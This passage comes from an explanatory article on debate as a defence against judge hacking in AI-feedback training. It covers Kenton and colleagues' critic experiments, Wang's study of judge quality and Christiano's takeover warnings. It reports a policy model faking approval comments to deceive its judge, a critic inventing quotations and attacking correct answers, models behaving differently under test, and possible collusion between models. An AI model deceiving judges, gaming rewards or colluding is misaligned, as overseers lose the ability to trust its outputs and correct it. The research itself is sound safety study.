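So debate recovered about 45 percent of what the model lost by learning from a fallible judge. That gain is only two percentage points, or about one extra problem in 50.

The critic made a much larger difference after the peak. When the judge worked alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, as in the example of the hospital reports. With a critic, her accuracy stayed close to its peak for the rest of training. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak. They could see when accuracy peaked only because they had the correct answers. A developer who trains a model to write policy reports doesn't have those answers and can't tell when to stop, but stopping late does no damage if accuracy stays level.

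To find out what was happening to the judge, the researchers tracked the correlation between its verdicts and the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of correct answers rejected. The correlation is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge who guesses. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, the correlation is 0.69. If the judge later accepts 69 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, Alice's reward rises from 69 to 93 percent although her answers are no better, and the correlation falls to 0.33. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily when the judge worked alone but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

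The transcripts show that, without a critic, Alice learned to deceive the judge by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge or Bob, as if somebody had already approved her solution. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

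Part of the stability may come from slower learning. Debate was unstable at the usual learning rate, so the researchers used a quarter of it, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice changed less at each step, which might only have delayed the hacking. But slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak, and after about 40 percent of training neither Alice nor Bob was clearly still improving against the other. Still, a run without a critic at the lower learning rate would have been a fairer comparison. There were also only three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with correct answers.

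The researchers also tried simpler remedies. In one, the judge compared two solutions, as in ordinary reward learning, but Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Asking Alice to write short numbered steps did not help either.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob is also rewarded for persuading the judge, so he can hack it too. In early trials without a length limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she gets the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she can't learn from it. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for exceeding the limit. All three limits worked about equally well. The researchers expect debate training to result in judge hacking by default unless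 developers restrict the players in a similar way.

The limit did not make Bob honest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. Some of his critiques pointed out steps Alice really had skipped, and others quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before voting, Bob invented quotations and put false accusations in capital letters. Adding a rebuttal from Alice then helped, and the weakened judge trained her almost as well as the normal judge had with a critique alone.

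A word limit also has a drawback that mathematics problems may not reveal. A critic can point out a skipped step in one sentence, but explaining why a survival forecast for heart patients is biased may take a page, so a critic limited to 150 words could fail to convince the judge of a real flaw. Another result suggests that persuading the judge is the main difficulty. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

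A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, went less well. It used easier mathematics problems, most of which the model could already solve, and capped how long the model could reason. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge became less accurate because the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotional language. The critic had no strict word limit and always spoke last. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with a solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

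In both experiments, the solutions improved even though the critic tried to exploit the judge. The experiments differ on whether the judge stayed accurate, and the strict word limit, the harder problems and the more capable models could each explain the difference. They also don't establish how much the critic needs to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice gave no benefit. But in an experiment that imitated training by picking the best of several answers, adding a critic helped and optimising the critic added little.

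Matching the rewards to the theory's assumptions does not guarantee success either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou did this when they trained language models on the version of debate in which one side estimates probabilities, and they still found misaligned incentives.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

If every judge can be fooled eventually, developers need to know what makes it happen sooner. It may depend on the gap in ability between the policy and the judge, since a more capable policy should fool a judge more easily, or on the quality of the judge itself. Wang (2026) compared these two explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training small models on school mathematics with different AI judges. The table gives the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps.

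| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Better judges were fooled less, but no judge made the policy measurably better at mathematics. Training this small policy on correct answers didn't clearly improve it either. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by about five percentage points when trained on correct answers, but didn't improve with any of the judges.

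Many of the wrong answers that judges accepted looked ordinary. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy got every step right until the end, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer.

Wang then looked for cases where the two explanations predict different results. The 3-billion judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than the 7-billion judge was ahead of the larger one. If this gap determined how soon a judge was fooled, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge, but its policy fooled it about three and a half times sooner. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end (a correlation of −0.69).

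This favours the judge's quality as the explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to rule out an effect of the gap. In nearly all of them, the judge was at least as capable as the policy, whereas supporters of debate worry most about judges that are less capable than the policy. Size was not a reliable guide to quality. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different developers, ended up accepting between 47 and 89 percent of the same policy's wrong answers. Developers could at least measure how often a judge accepts wrong answers before a long training run, instead of choosing the largest model they can afford.

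### The argument over whether to continue

Paul Christiano helped invent both RLHF and debate, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

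Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports an expert's point that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator appears to want. The results from o3 support this. In an interview summarised by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft.

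His percentages are personal judgements, and no experiment described here measures the risk of a takeover. The experiments are relevant to the narrower claim that checks which work now will stop working as models become more capable.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion article also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the developers' case for continuing. Programs can't check most of what people want from AI systems, including whether code will be easy to maintain. People can't judge everything either, because a single attempt at a long task may run to millions of words or more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to judge the next, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. If so, they argue, the judges should be as hard to fool as possible. They also see debate as a way to stop cheating from spreading,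 since a model that is never rewarded for a trick is less likely to learn that the end justifies the means.

They do not object in principle to the critic, Bob, lying, because developers discard him after training and keep only Alice, whose answers should be able to withstand the strongest attack. They are less comfortable with Bob's capital letters, which test the judge more than they test Alice's solution. They also concede that debate works only if both sides are trying to win. Two systems that already shared a hidden goal could agree to deceive the judge, so training has to begin with systems that do not yet collude.

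Christiano and the developers agree that a fixed judge on its own will eventually be fooled. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect the same of any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. The disagreement is about whether an opponent prevents this or only delays it. Mathematics problems cannot settle that question, because developers could have used the correct answers for those problems instead.

### A test on tasks without known answers

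A better test would use work like the reports on heart policies. Researchers would train one model with a judge alone and another with a judge and a critic, at the same learning rate, and save versions of both throughout training. They would then need a measure of quality that neither model had trained against. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training. This would be inexpensive, but the stronger judge might miss the same flaws as the weaker one. In another experiment by Kenton and colleagues, tricks that worked on the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, and they might carry over to new judges too.

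Some of the verdicts should therefore come from specialists who have days to spend on each report and access to the data, but don't know which version wrote it. They would compare reports from the end of training with those from earlier versions. They may disagree about how many years of life outweigh a death on the waiting list, so they should judge only errors and omissions. About 800 independent comparisons would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference of 55 to 45.

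If the specialists preferred the earlier reports while the judge's scores kept rising, the critic would have failed. If they found the last reports at least as good, and the model trained without a critic had become worse, debate would have passed a test that matters in practice. The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with more capable models and the same judge. If Christiano is right, the decline will return as the models improve. The developers hope the critic will improve along with the writer and prevent it.

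The researchers should also apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to the finished model. They could train one copy on documents describing a judge that never checks survival forecasts, and another on documents describing a judge that always does. If the first copy's forecasts became careless, the good reports would have depended on the model's belief that somebody was checking.
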